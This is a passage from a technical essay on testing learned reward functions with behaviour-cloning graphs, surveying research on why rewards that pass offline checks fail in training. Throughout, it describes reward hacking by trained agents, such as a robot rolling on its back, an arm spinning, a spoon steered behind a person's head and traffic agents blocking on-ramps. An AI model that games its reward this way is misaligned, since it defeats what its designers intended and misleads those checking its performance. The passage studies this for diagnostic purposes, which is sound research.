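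Li's team explain that offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the recordings don't cover. If the recordings mostly contain good behaviour, staying close to them is enough, whatever the reward. In a small grid task, for example, the recordings stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, and the longest ones reached the goal. Agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards solved the task, while a behaviour clone failed. The team say that agents which learn by trial and error, as Freund's do, lack this robustness. The exception therefore doesn't apply to Freund's agents, but it would apply to anyone who used a BC graph to choose a reward for offline training.

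### Strong and weak warning signs

For a fixed reward, the most informative comparison is between the curve's height at expert level and its height everywhere else. If a mediocre clone has a higher learned return than a clone that matches the expert, expert behaviour cannot be the best policy for that reward, and a learner that optimises well will learn a different policy. A graph that falls throughout is therefore strong evidence that training will fail. A flat graph is nearly as bad, because expert behaviour earns no more reward than a beginner's.

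Plotting the discounted returns as well is worthwhile before rejecting a reward with such a graph. If all episodes start in much the same state, and the graph falls without discounting but rises with it, shaping is a likely cause. However, discounting gives more weight to early steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. On HalfCheetah, these are the first five seconds, when the robot is still getting up to speed. The EPIC distance avoids the problem by removing shaping before it compares two rewards.

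A dip is much weaker evidence that training will fail if the curve later rises above the earlier peak, as it does in the example with $x$ and $y$. The dip shows that the clones passed through policies that score lower under the reward, but a learner may never go near those policies. A fall that begins only beyond expert level is even weaker evidence, and an exact estimator of an imitation reward would produce one. It is more concerning if the curve peaks well short of expert level and never reaches that height again, especially if this remains true when a single estimator scores all the nearby rollouts.

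## Why can a reward pass the test and still fail in training?

A BC graph checks a learned reward only on the states that half-trained imitators reach. A reinforcement-learning agent can reach other states. It tries many actions and repeats whatever earns more learned reward, so it tends to end up where that reward is too high. If no imitator reaches those states, the graph cannot show the error.

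*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, argues that a reward model should ideally be accurate even in states the agent has never visited. It treats unfamiliar states as a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training with a good reward model can sometimes correct a bad policy.

### One overvalued behaviour

Suppose a robot has four behaviours and can switch between them at any step. The learned reward is exact for three of them.

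| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 |
| Walking | 2 | 2 |
| Running | 5 | 5 |
| Rolling on its back | −1 | 8 |

Three saved clones each act for 1,000 steps. The first stands for 600 steps and walks for 400. The second stands for 200, walks for 500 and runs for 300. The third walks for 100 and runs for 900. Their true returns are 800, 2,500 and 4,700, and their learned returns are the same, so the graph is a straight line. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will spend the whole episode rolling on its back, which none of the clones did. Its learned return is 8,000, but its true return is −1,000, which is 6,000 less than it would earn by running the whole time.

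A random policy could reveal the problem. If it spends a quarter of its time on each behaviour, it has a true return of 1,500 and a learned return of 3,750, which puts it above the second clone. But this only works if the robot can easily start rolling by chance. Suppose it starts to roll only after choosing the right one of four actions five times in a row. A random policy would then roll about once in 1,000 steps, and one such step widens the gap between the learned and true returns by only 9 points. That difference would be too small to notice on a graph, but an agent in training could discover rolling and learn to repeat it.

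Even random errors can make a reward fail in training. Suppose a reward has independent random errors in 10,000 unvisited states, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is right on average, but the largest error will typically be about 3.9. An agent that looks for the highest learned reward is likely to find a state with an error of this size.

The example uses one fixed reward, whereas an adversarial method keeps retraining its estimator on the agent's latest steps. Once the agent starts to roll, the estimator is trained on many examples of rolling from the agent and none from the expert, so the next updates should lower the reward for rolling. A BC graph shows neither the mistake nor the correction, because no clone rolls. The correction may come too late, or the agent may move on to another overvalued behaviour. RegularNet's agents probably stood still despite a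 good graph, which suggests that retraining doesn't always solve the problem.

### From small errors to large regret

A policy's regret is the true return it loses compared with the best possible policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies how regret depends on a reward's accuracy. It uses the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward has a small average error on the data but its optimal policy has high regret. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) summarises the result by saying that a policy can have high regret when it moves away from the training data, even if the reward's training error is small.

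A short derivation shows when this can happen. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward per step and $\hat J$ its average learned reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best for the learned one. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

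The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward. The first bracket is at most the reward's average error on the steps that $\pi^*$ takes, and the last bracket is at most its average error on the steps that $\hat\pi$ takes. Good clones take much the same steps as the expert, so a BC graph gives some information about the first bracket, but none about the last unless $\hat\pi$ also behaves like a clone.

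Now let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error on the data, and suppose that neither policy visits any state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2C\varepsilon.$$

With $C = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the regret is at most 0.06 per step, or 60 over a HalfCheetah episode. If the data include every possible pair, some finite $C$ holds for all policies, and a small enough error guarantees low regret.

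The error may have to be tiny, though. If the rarest pair makes up one step in 10,000, $C$ can be as high as 10,000, and the average error must be below 0.000005 to guarantee a regret below 0.1 per step. If rolling makes up one step in 10,000 of the robot's data, the error of 9 on that step raises the average error by only 0.0009, yet the optimal policy for the learned reward still loses 6 per step. For any error above zero that a tester accepts, there is a data set in which rolling is rare enough for this reward to pass.

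No finite data set can include all of HalfCheetah's states, so any guarantee in that environment has to limit how far the agent may stray from the data.

### Keeping the agent close to the data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on a reward learned from people's preferences, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, analyse what such a penalty can guarantee. They assume that a learned or hand-written reward has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the steps a base policy takes. They define reward hacking as when an agent that optimises this reward gets a lower true return than the base policy.

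Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a slightly tighter version of Laidlaw's bound. Let $p$ be the agent's gain in learned reward over the base policy, with gains measured in standard deviations of the per-step reward under the base policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{base}}(s,a)}\right] - 1.$$

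The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's visits have moved from the base policy's. For an agent that spends all its time on one state-action pair, it equals $1/q - 1$, where $q$ is the share of the base policy's steps spent there. With a correlation of 0.9, if the pair makes up a third of the base policy's steps and $p$ is 1, the true gain is at least 0.46. At the same correlation, if the pair makes up one step in 101 and $p$ is 2, the lower bound drops to −2.5, so the agent may be much worse than the base policy even though its learned reward has risen more than in the first case. If the base policy never visits the pair, there is no bound.

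Laidlaw's team trained agents on flawed rewards in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the flawed reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the agent learned to block on-ramps so cars already on the highway could go faster. The table gives the median true return over five seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on visits (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
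|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every environment. The usual RLHF penalty compares the actions that the agent and the base policy choose in each state. This works less well in long tasks, because small changes in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states and actions that the agent visits prevented this.

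A penalty can also limit how much an agent improves. In the pandemic task, the penalised agents' returns stayed much closer to the base policy's return than to the return achieved by training on the true reward. An agent penalised for departing from mediocre clones would have the same problem.

If the BC graph is good, these results suggest penalising the agent for leaving the region that the clones cover. They don't show that a good graph guarantees success in training, partly because $r$ is a correlation over single steps, while the graph compares whole-episode returns.

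### Rewards that predict preferences but train bad agents

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how a reward can do well on unseen data and still fail in training. The researchers used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained an expert on the true reward, added different amounts of noise to its actions, and labelled 52,326 pairs of the resulting runs according to the true reward. They tested the rewards learned from these pairs on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, and trained agents on the learned rewards for a million steps, with three seeds each. In table cells with two numbers, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward.

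| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the bad agent had a higher return under the learned reward than the good one. The failure therefore came from the reward, not from the training algorithm.

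The reaching agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, runs with a higher true reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the learned reward increased a little with speed. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the agent reached speeds far outside the data. In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The agent therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

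A BC graph would probably have missed both faults. The test runs came from an expert with varying amounts of noise, so they were much like runs from clones of varying quality, and the rewards ranked them well. Adding random runs might not have helped, since the noise in the training data went up to fully random actions. A single run from the trained agent would have exposed either fault. On the reaching task, it would appear at the top left of the graph, with a learned return of 45 and a true return of −43. For the feeding task, someone who suspected the fault could also record a run in which the spoon overshoots the mouth.

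Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made such failures worse:

- **Distractor features.** The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the effort. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the agent. It also raised test accuracy slightly, but far less than it improved the agent.
- **Noisy preferences.** The team simulated annotators who choose more randomly between similar runs, give less weight to early steps, skip pairs in which both runs are bad, or make a mistake 10% of the time. With random choices or skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, yet the agents were far worse.
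- **Missing information.** When the feeding reward could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

Clones would have been more likely to expose the last of these faults. A half-trained clone may well bring the spoon close to the mouth but spill the food, and that run would have a high learned return and a low true return.

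The noisy-preference experiments also show that the choice of test data can change which rewards look more accurate. On the data used to fit the rewards, those learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward, in EPIC distance, than those learned from perfect preferences. On the steps that agents took during reinforcement learning, the rewards learned from noisy preferences were further from the true reward.

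Tien's team penalised agents for straying from the reward's training data, but the agents performed even worse because they found ways to exploit the penalty too. Both this penalty and Laidlaw's relied on a trained discriminator, so the success of this approach seems to depend on the task or on details of the method.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built grid tasks with a deliberately misleading clue. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and calms when it stops. If every recorded run goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success perfectly. A learned reward that relies on the water is then high wherever the agent stops. In a task with a row of lava, ordinary preference learning gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five seeds, because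 the learned reward tracked the goal in some seeds and the water in others. A method that chose more informative comparisons reached 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

Clones could expose this fault if some of them got stuck on the way to the goal. A recording of an agent that never moves would certainly expose it, and would take almost no effort to make.

Researchers still use the kind of test that these rewards can pass. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains agents on its learned rewards in simpler tasks, but on two harder tasks it only tests whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones.

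### New agents on finished rewards

In the maze task and three of the Atari games described earlier, new agents failed on finished rewards that had worked for the agents trained alongside them. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this on HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. A first agent, the sampler, produced runs while a reward model learned from comparisons of 50-step segments of those runs. They then froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. They varied the sampler's training from one million to eight million total steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

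Longer training improved the samplers but made the new agents worse, probably because a reward learned mostly from comparisons of good running gives poor guidance to an agent that is just starting to learn. With eight million steps, the sampler soon became good and nearly all the segments showed fast running, whereas with one million the segments covered the whole range from bad to good.

A BC graph would have a fair chance of catching this. Its rollouts range from beginner to expert, so unlike the comparisons or held-out segments from the sampler, they include slow, clumsy running. But an untrained network moves differently from a half-trained clone. A few rollouts from networks with random weights would show how the reward scores a new agent's initial behaviour.

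The learned reward in the team's second experiment has a fault that testing on clones' trajectories would not reveal. Two rooms in a 20 × 20 grid are joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler mostly stayed there, so the reward model saw little of the outer room and sometimes gave high rewards to cells in it. Some new agents trained on this reward did much better than the sampler, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. A clone of a good agent would also stay in the inner room. On a grid this small, a tester can find such errors by scoring every cell. For a robot, the tester could instead start some rollouts in unusual states.

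Averaging five reward models fixed the problem in this grid, and every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because separately trained models tend to make different errors where they have no data. In the earlier example with 10,000 unvisited states, averaging five models with independent errors would shrink the largest error from about 3.9 to about 1.7. It would not remove errors that all five models share, such as a preference for high joint speeds that comes from the data.

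Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same weakness. *EvIL* (2024) reports that agents trained from scratch on rewards from conventional inverse reinforcement learning consistently failed to become optimal, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from.

### Reward models that go out of date

In RLHF, the reward model is usually trained on pairs of responses written by the starting model, which was trained to imitate human-written examples. As RLHF changes the starting model, its responses become less like the ones in those pairs. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited data from the starting model may not help if the reward model is too simple to represent the true preferences exactly.

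Suppose a single number $x$ describes each response, the response's true quality is $2x - x^2$, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. Responses from the starting model are spread evenly around $x = 0$, where the best line has a slope of 2. The line ranks these responses well, so training pushes $x$ upwards. True quality peaks at $x = 1$, but the learned reward keeps rising. At $x = 3$ the learned reward is 6 and the true quality is −3. A line fitted to responses around $x = 1$ would have a slope of zero, and training would stop at the best response.

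Ackermann's team get a similar effect without collecting new data. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. On a toy task with two-dimensional actions, a fixed reward model quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model twice brought the policy close to the best possible one.

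They also trained language models to summarise online posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. For a one-billion-parameter model, summaries from standard training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and the new method raised this to 73.6%. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 47.3% to 75.4%.

Part of this gain came from resetting the usual penalty, so that it keeps the model close to its most recent version instead of the original one. In a comparison with a single seed, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. The team also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a ratio of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. The language experiments are therefore a weaker test of the reweighting than the toy task.

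The reward model learned from the kind of responses the starting model produces, so a graph made from saved versions of that model, the closest equivalent of a BC graph, would not have revealed the loss of accuracy. Responses from partway through reinforcement learning would have revealed it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, for the same reason, accuracy on the prompts used in training predicts the trained model's quality much better than accuracy on a general benchmark.

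Several recent methods update the reward model during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the model's current responses, which sped up training and improved the final policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves it using groups of new responses from the current model. Such updates make RLHF more like adversarial imitation, with the same complications. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) points out that the policy then generates the data its reward model learns from next, so each can affect the other's mistakes.

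A reward's accuracy doesn't always decline during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward on all 25,600 answers that a small language model produced over 100 training steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout, so on average the reward never overvalued the model's answers. However, 100 steps is a short run, and these answers were simply right or wrong. The reward also helped less than it might have, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, and the model could learn almost nothing from those groups.

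### Which trajectories to add

The easiest rollouts to add to a BC graph are those from an agent that doesn't move and from networks with random weights. They take only a few episodes and would reveal a reward that is too high for standing still or wrong for untrained policies. They would not reveal the problem with the spinning arm, because spinning takes sustained effort in one direction.

Finding such faults requires a search. A simple one starts with a good clone and a frozen estimator, makes small random changes to the clone's weights, and keeps each change that raises the learned return. If the true return falls while the learned return rises, the estimator has an error that an agent could exploit. This is a crude form of reinforcement learning, but it needs no value function and can stop at the first clear failure.

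A short training run is more realistic, because the estimator changes along with the agent. On HalfCheetah, 40 updates of Freund's estimator would take 40,000 environment steps, an eighth of a full run. The agent's rollouts can go on the same graph as the clones', in a different colour. Each of the agent's rollouts is scored by the estimator in use at the time, which should also score the expert's trajectory so that the two scores are comparable. If a rollout scores higher than the expert's trajectory but has a low true return, the learned reward is encouraging the wrong behaviour.

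A short run can still miss a failure that develops late. In Ackermann's toy task, the true reward rose before it fell, so stopping early would have made the reward look sound. Tien's agents trained for a million steps, and the published results don't show how soon their behaviour went wrong.

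## How can the choice of trajectories create a false correlation?

A reward that encodes nothing about the task can still produce a rising graph if some other property of the trajectories, most obviously episode length, increases with the true return.

### Longer episodes earn more

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls, so better policies have longer episodes. The table shows three episodes and the learned returns they would get from three rewards. The first reward has learned nothing and gives 1 for every step. The second ranks behaviour backwards, giving the worst episode the most reward per step. The third is an exact log density ratio, which becomes more negative as the robot behaves less like the expert.

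| Steps | True return | Constant reward | Backwards reward | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 (3 per step) | −100 (−1 per step) |
| 300 | 950 | 300 | 600 (2 per step) | −150 (−0.5 per step) |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 (1 per step) | −200 (−0.2 per step) |
| Pearson correlation with true return | | above 0.999 | 0.97 | −0.95 |

The constant reward looks almost perfect, the backwards reward looks very good, and the log density ratio, the only correct estimator, looks terrible. Its average on the agent's own steps is never positive, so additional steps tend to lower the total.

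Plotting the average reward per step corrects all three results. The constant reward becomes a flat line, the backwards reward falls and the log density ratio rises. But an agent in training maximises the sum, so the downward slope in the last column also points to a real risk: an agent trained on this reward could increase its return by falling over sooner. For robots that can fall, it makes sense to plot both the average, to see how the reward scores behaviour, and the sum, to see what the agent has an incentive to do.

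The easiest control is to add a constant reward of 1 per step to the comparison. If a learned reward has a correlation of 0.95 on Hopper and the constant reward has 0.93, the 0.95 is very weak evidence that the learned reward is good. IQ-Learn's correlation of 0.99 on Hopper is hard to interpret without this baseline.

### Rewards with only one sign

The same problem affects training. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that adversarial methods usually give zero reward for every step after an episode ends. The sign of the reward then determines whether the agent should prolong the episode. One common version of GAIL uses $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative and so always favours surviving, while another uses $\log D$, which is never positive and so favours ending the episode early.

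They tested the effect of the reward's sign alone by training a Hopper agent with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every state-action pair. This gave a constant reward of log 2, about 0.69 per step. The agent used no demonstrations, yet it reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behaviour cloning. RegularNet's agents scored 0.29 of the expert's return on Hopper, so their reward may have been no more useful for training than this constant.

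A positive reward is harmful when the agent should finish quickly. In an example from the same paper, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A worse agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both agents' steps, so $D$ is ½ and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other agent's, so $D$ is ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. The step back never occurs in the expert's data, so its reward is 0. Without discounting, the expert's return is 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, and the worse agent's is 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48. The worse route therefore has the higher learned return even though the discriminator is exact.

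Kostrikov and colleagues saw this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With the positive reward, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations.

A reward that can take either sign doesn't remove the problem on the left side of a BC graph, where the agents are beginners. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that such rewards are unbiased and can overcome both problems, which it calls survival bias and termination bias. But Kostrikov and colleagues found that AIRL's log ratio, which can take either sign, still causes trouble early in training. The discriminator can easily distinguish a beginner from the expert, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

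Their own solution is to learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. They add an "absorbing" state that the agent enters and never leaves, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. Padding every rollout to 1,000 steps with this state does the same for a BC graph. If the estimator gives the absorbing state −3 per step, the three log-density-ratio returns in the table become −2,800, −2,250 and −200, which are in the right order.

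*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes a direct check for sign bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method that always favours long episodes does well on the first version and badly on the second, so testing on only one of them could make a biased method look excellent.

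### Why fixed-length episodes are safer

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, warns that tests with variable episode lengths can be "deeply misleading". An environment's designers choose when an episode ends, and this choice reveals information about the true reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the episode ends when the pole falls, a method only has to learn that the reward is positive. By default, the library blocks training of AIRL, GAIL and preference-based rewards on tasks like this. It still allows behaviour cloning, which learns from single steps and so can't exploit the episode's length.

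According to the library's developers, learning a reward for the absorbing state only partly solves the problem. It removes the advantage that some algorithms get from the sign of their reward, but every algorithm can still learn from when the episode ends. The developers recommend fixed-length tasks, and a sister project, seals, offers fixed-length versions of many of the usual robot benchmarks. On a fixed-length Hopper, a robot that falls after 100 steps spends the other 900 on the ground, and the estimator has to score those steps too. A constant reward of 1 per step then gives every rollout a total of 1,000 and produces a flat line.

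HalfCheetah already has fixed-length episodes, so episode length can't explain any of the graphs that Freund and colleagues published. It would be a problem for anyone who repeated their test on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant or Humanoid without making the episodes a fixed length.

### A clock can pass the test

Elapsed time can create a false correlation even when all episodes have the same length. The clearest evidence comes from robot reward models, which estimate from video how well a robot is doing its task. A common test is value-order correlation, the correlation between a model's progress estimates and elapsed time over a successful demonstration. Progress should rise as the robot gets closer to finishing, but a model that only tracked elapsed time would also score highly on this test.

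*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, many of which show the robot failing or losing progress. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task. The team then checked whether the models' scores fell when the robot lost progress. The F1 score in the table is high only if a model detects most of these losses and raises few false alarms.

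| Model | Value-order correlation | F1 for lost progress |
|---|---|---|
| Clock (ignores the video) | 1.000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 |

The clock has a higher value-order correlation than every model, but it can't detect lost progress. RoboReward has a higher correlation than VLAC-Cut but is much worse at detecting lost progress. For nearly two thirds of the models, scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most videos where the robot lost progress or never finished. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf after about 20 seconds. The team plotted nine models' scores for this video. Five models' scores fell after the accident, while two models' scores ended higher than before it.

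*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had value-order correlations of 0.989 on familiar kinds of video and 0.997 on unfamiliar ones. On a separate set of 40 two-armed robot episodes, it detected none of the steps that human annotators labelled as failures. The team's own model, Flora-Rewarder, detected 53% of them, though it also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. All seven models in the comparison had correlations of at least 0.97 on the unfamiliar videos, so the measure barely distinguished them.

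Simple baselines also help with other measures. In the survey's videos, about nine in ten changes in progress were improvements. A program that always predicts improvement would have an F1 of about 0.95 for gains and 0 for losses, an average of 0.47. Half of the specialised models that used a single camera did worse than such a program.

### The clock in a behaviour-cloning run

Clones mostly improve during training, so anything else that rises from one checkpoint to the next will correlate with the true return. A reward that rises with time within an episode does not have this effect among rollouts of the same length, because a BC graph sums the reward over the whole episode and the rise adds the same amount to each total.

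Suppose estimator $i$, which scores rollout $i$, assigns every step a reward of $0.001\,i$ regardless of what the robot does. Over 1,000 steps, rollout 1 gets a learned return of 1 and rollout 375 gets 375. If the clone improves steadily, both rank correlations are 1. An estimator with an unknown constant, like the one in the coupled flows, could produce part of this effect if its constant happened to drift upwards.

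As a control, one can plot the save number against the true return and compare this correlation with the learned reward's. This baseline may be hard to beat on HalfCheetah, where the true return mostly rises with the save number.

Saves where the clone gets worse are more informative. If the true return drops from 4,000 to 2,500 between two saves, a clock still rises, but a good estimator should give the second rollout a lower score, unless the slower clone happens to move more like the expert. One can count how often the learned return falls when the true return falls by a large amount, as the robot survey counts lost progress. Erratic training makes a BC graph harder to read but produces more of these cases.

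### How the spread of quality changes the correlation

A correlation depends on which clones are on the graph as well as on the reward. Suppose the learned return equals the true return plus a random error with a standard deviation of 300. If the true returns have a standard deviation of $s$, the expected correlation is about

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 300^2}}.$$

| Clones on the graph | Standard deviation of true returns | Correlation |
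|---|---|---|
| Beginner to expert | 2,000 | 0.99 |
| Fairly good to expert | 300 | 0.71 |
| Near expert only | 100 | 0.32 |

The reward and its errors are the same in every row. Two papers that report correlations of 0.99 and 0.32 may therefore have equally good rewards, so a comparison is only fair if both rewards score the same trajectories.

A wide spread can also hide serious errors. Suppose three bad clones have true returns of 0, 100 and 200 and learned returns of 30, 20 and 10. Three good clones have true returns of 4,800, 4,900 and 5,000 and learned returns of 110, 100 and 90. The learned reward separates the good clones from the bad ones but ranks the clones within each group backwards. The Pearson correlation is still 0.97. The rank correlations partly reveal the problem, since Spearman's is 0.54 and Kendall's is 0.20, but they would also be high if there were many groups with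 only a few clones in each.

The control is to divide the clones into bands, for example by quarters of the expert's return, and compute a correlation within each. In this example, the correlation is −1 in both bands. An agent that has reached 4,800 would get a higher learned reward for slowing down, which the overall correlation doesn't show.

Within a narrow band, even a good reward will have a modest correlation, as the last row of the table shows. A low value is therefore a reason to reject a reward only if another reward does better on the same clones. A clearly negative value is more worrying, at least below expert level. Each band also needs enough rollouts, and a clone that improves quickly may pass through the middle bands in only a few saves. Saving more often there, or running each saved clone for several episodes, would provide more rollouts.

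### Why 375 points are not 375 samples

Neighbouring checkpoints of a cloned policy have almost the same weights and often make the same mistakes. If one checkpoint drags its back leg and the estimator happens to give this a high reward, the next ten may repeat the error. The points on a BC graph are therefore not independent, and a smooth curve can look like much stronger evidence than it is.

A standard approximation gives a sense of the size of the problem. Take the ups and downs of each return around its trend, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the correlations between neighbouring saves in the learned and true returns. If these correlations fade steadily with distance, $n$ saves carry about as much information about the correlation as

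$$n\,\frac{1-\rho_1\rho_2}{1+\rho_1\rho_2}$$

independent ones. With 375 saves and both correlations at 0.95, this is about 19. For two unrelated returns, chance correlations would then typically be around 0.23 in size, compared with 0.05 for 375 independent points. So a correlation of 0.3 around the trend, which looks convincing with 375 points, could easily be luck.

More saves from the same run won't help much, because neighbouring saves will just be more alike. Several cloning runs help more, and each should start from different random weights and, if there is enough data, use different demonstrations. One can then compute a correlation for each run and report how much it varies, treating a run rather than a save as the unit of evidence. Correlations of 0.90, 0.88, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 from five runs would be far more convincing than 0.95 from a single run.

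### When the estimator changes its scale

Each point on a BC graph comes from a different estimator, so the scores may not be comparable. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem during reinforcement learning in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*. Their method trains a network to predict whether an agent can get from one state to another in one step. The reward is high when the agent reaches a state from which it could join the expert's trajectory in one step. The network keeps learning while the agent trains, so the reward keeps changing.

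The team compared the learned and true returns over three million training steps on five robots. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, the learned return rose and then fell, while the true return did not. They suggest that the network became more accurate as the improving agent collected more data near the expert's states. A more accurate network gives lower rewards for states that only roughly resemble the expert's, so an agent can improve and still receive a lower learned return.

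They fixed this by dividing the agent's learned return by the expert's learned return from the same network. Suppose an early network gives the agent 600 and the expert 1,000, and a later one gives them 450 and 500. The agent's raw return falls from 600 to 450, but its relative return rises from 0.6 to 0.9. In the team's plots, the relative return correlated clearly and positively with the true return on all five robots.

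They then used the relative return to choose the best saved agent without looking at the true return. The chosen agents were 2% to 4% worse than the best ones available. For the coupled flows, they chose agents by training loss or took the last one, whichever worked better. Those agents were 3% to 7% worse than the best on four robots and 50% worse on Walker2d. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relative return, because the methods differed in their agents as well as in how they chose among them. If a method's agents are all about equally good, any way of choosing will give an agent close to the best.

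Episode length may also contribute to these correlations. The reward is never negative, and Chiang and colleagues sum it over the steps the agent survives. An agent that falls early therefore gets a low relative return even if the network has learned nothing useful. This can happen on four of the five robots, but not on HalfCheetah.

### Relative scores for a BC graph

Dividing by the expert's score doesn't work for a log density ratio, which can be zero or negative. Subtracting it does. For an exact estimator $i$, the expert's average score is $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_i)$, so the difference between the clone's score and the expert's is

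$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\,\|\,\rho_E) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_i).$$

The relative score is still zero when the clone matches the expert and negative otherwise, so the graph can be read the same way. Any constant in the estimator adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the earlier toy example with clone means of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the relative scores are −9, −4, −1, 0 and −1. When the reward's offset drifted down by 1, the clones with means 1 and 0 scored −0.5 and −1, which was the wrong order. The same two estimators give the expert 0.5 and −1, so the relative scores are −1 and 0, which is the right order.

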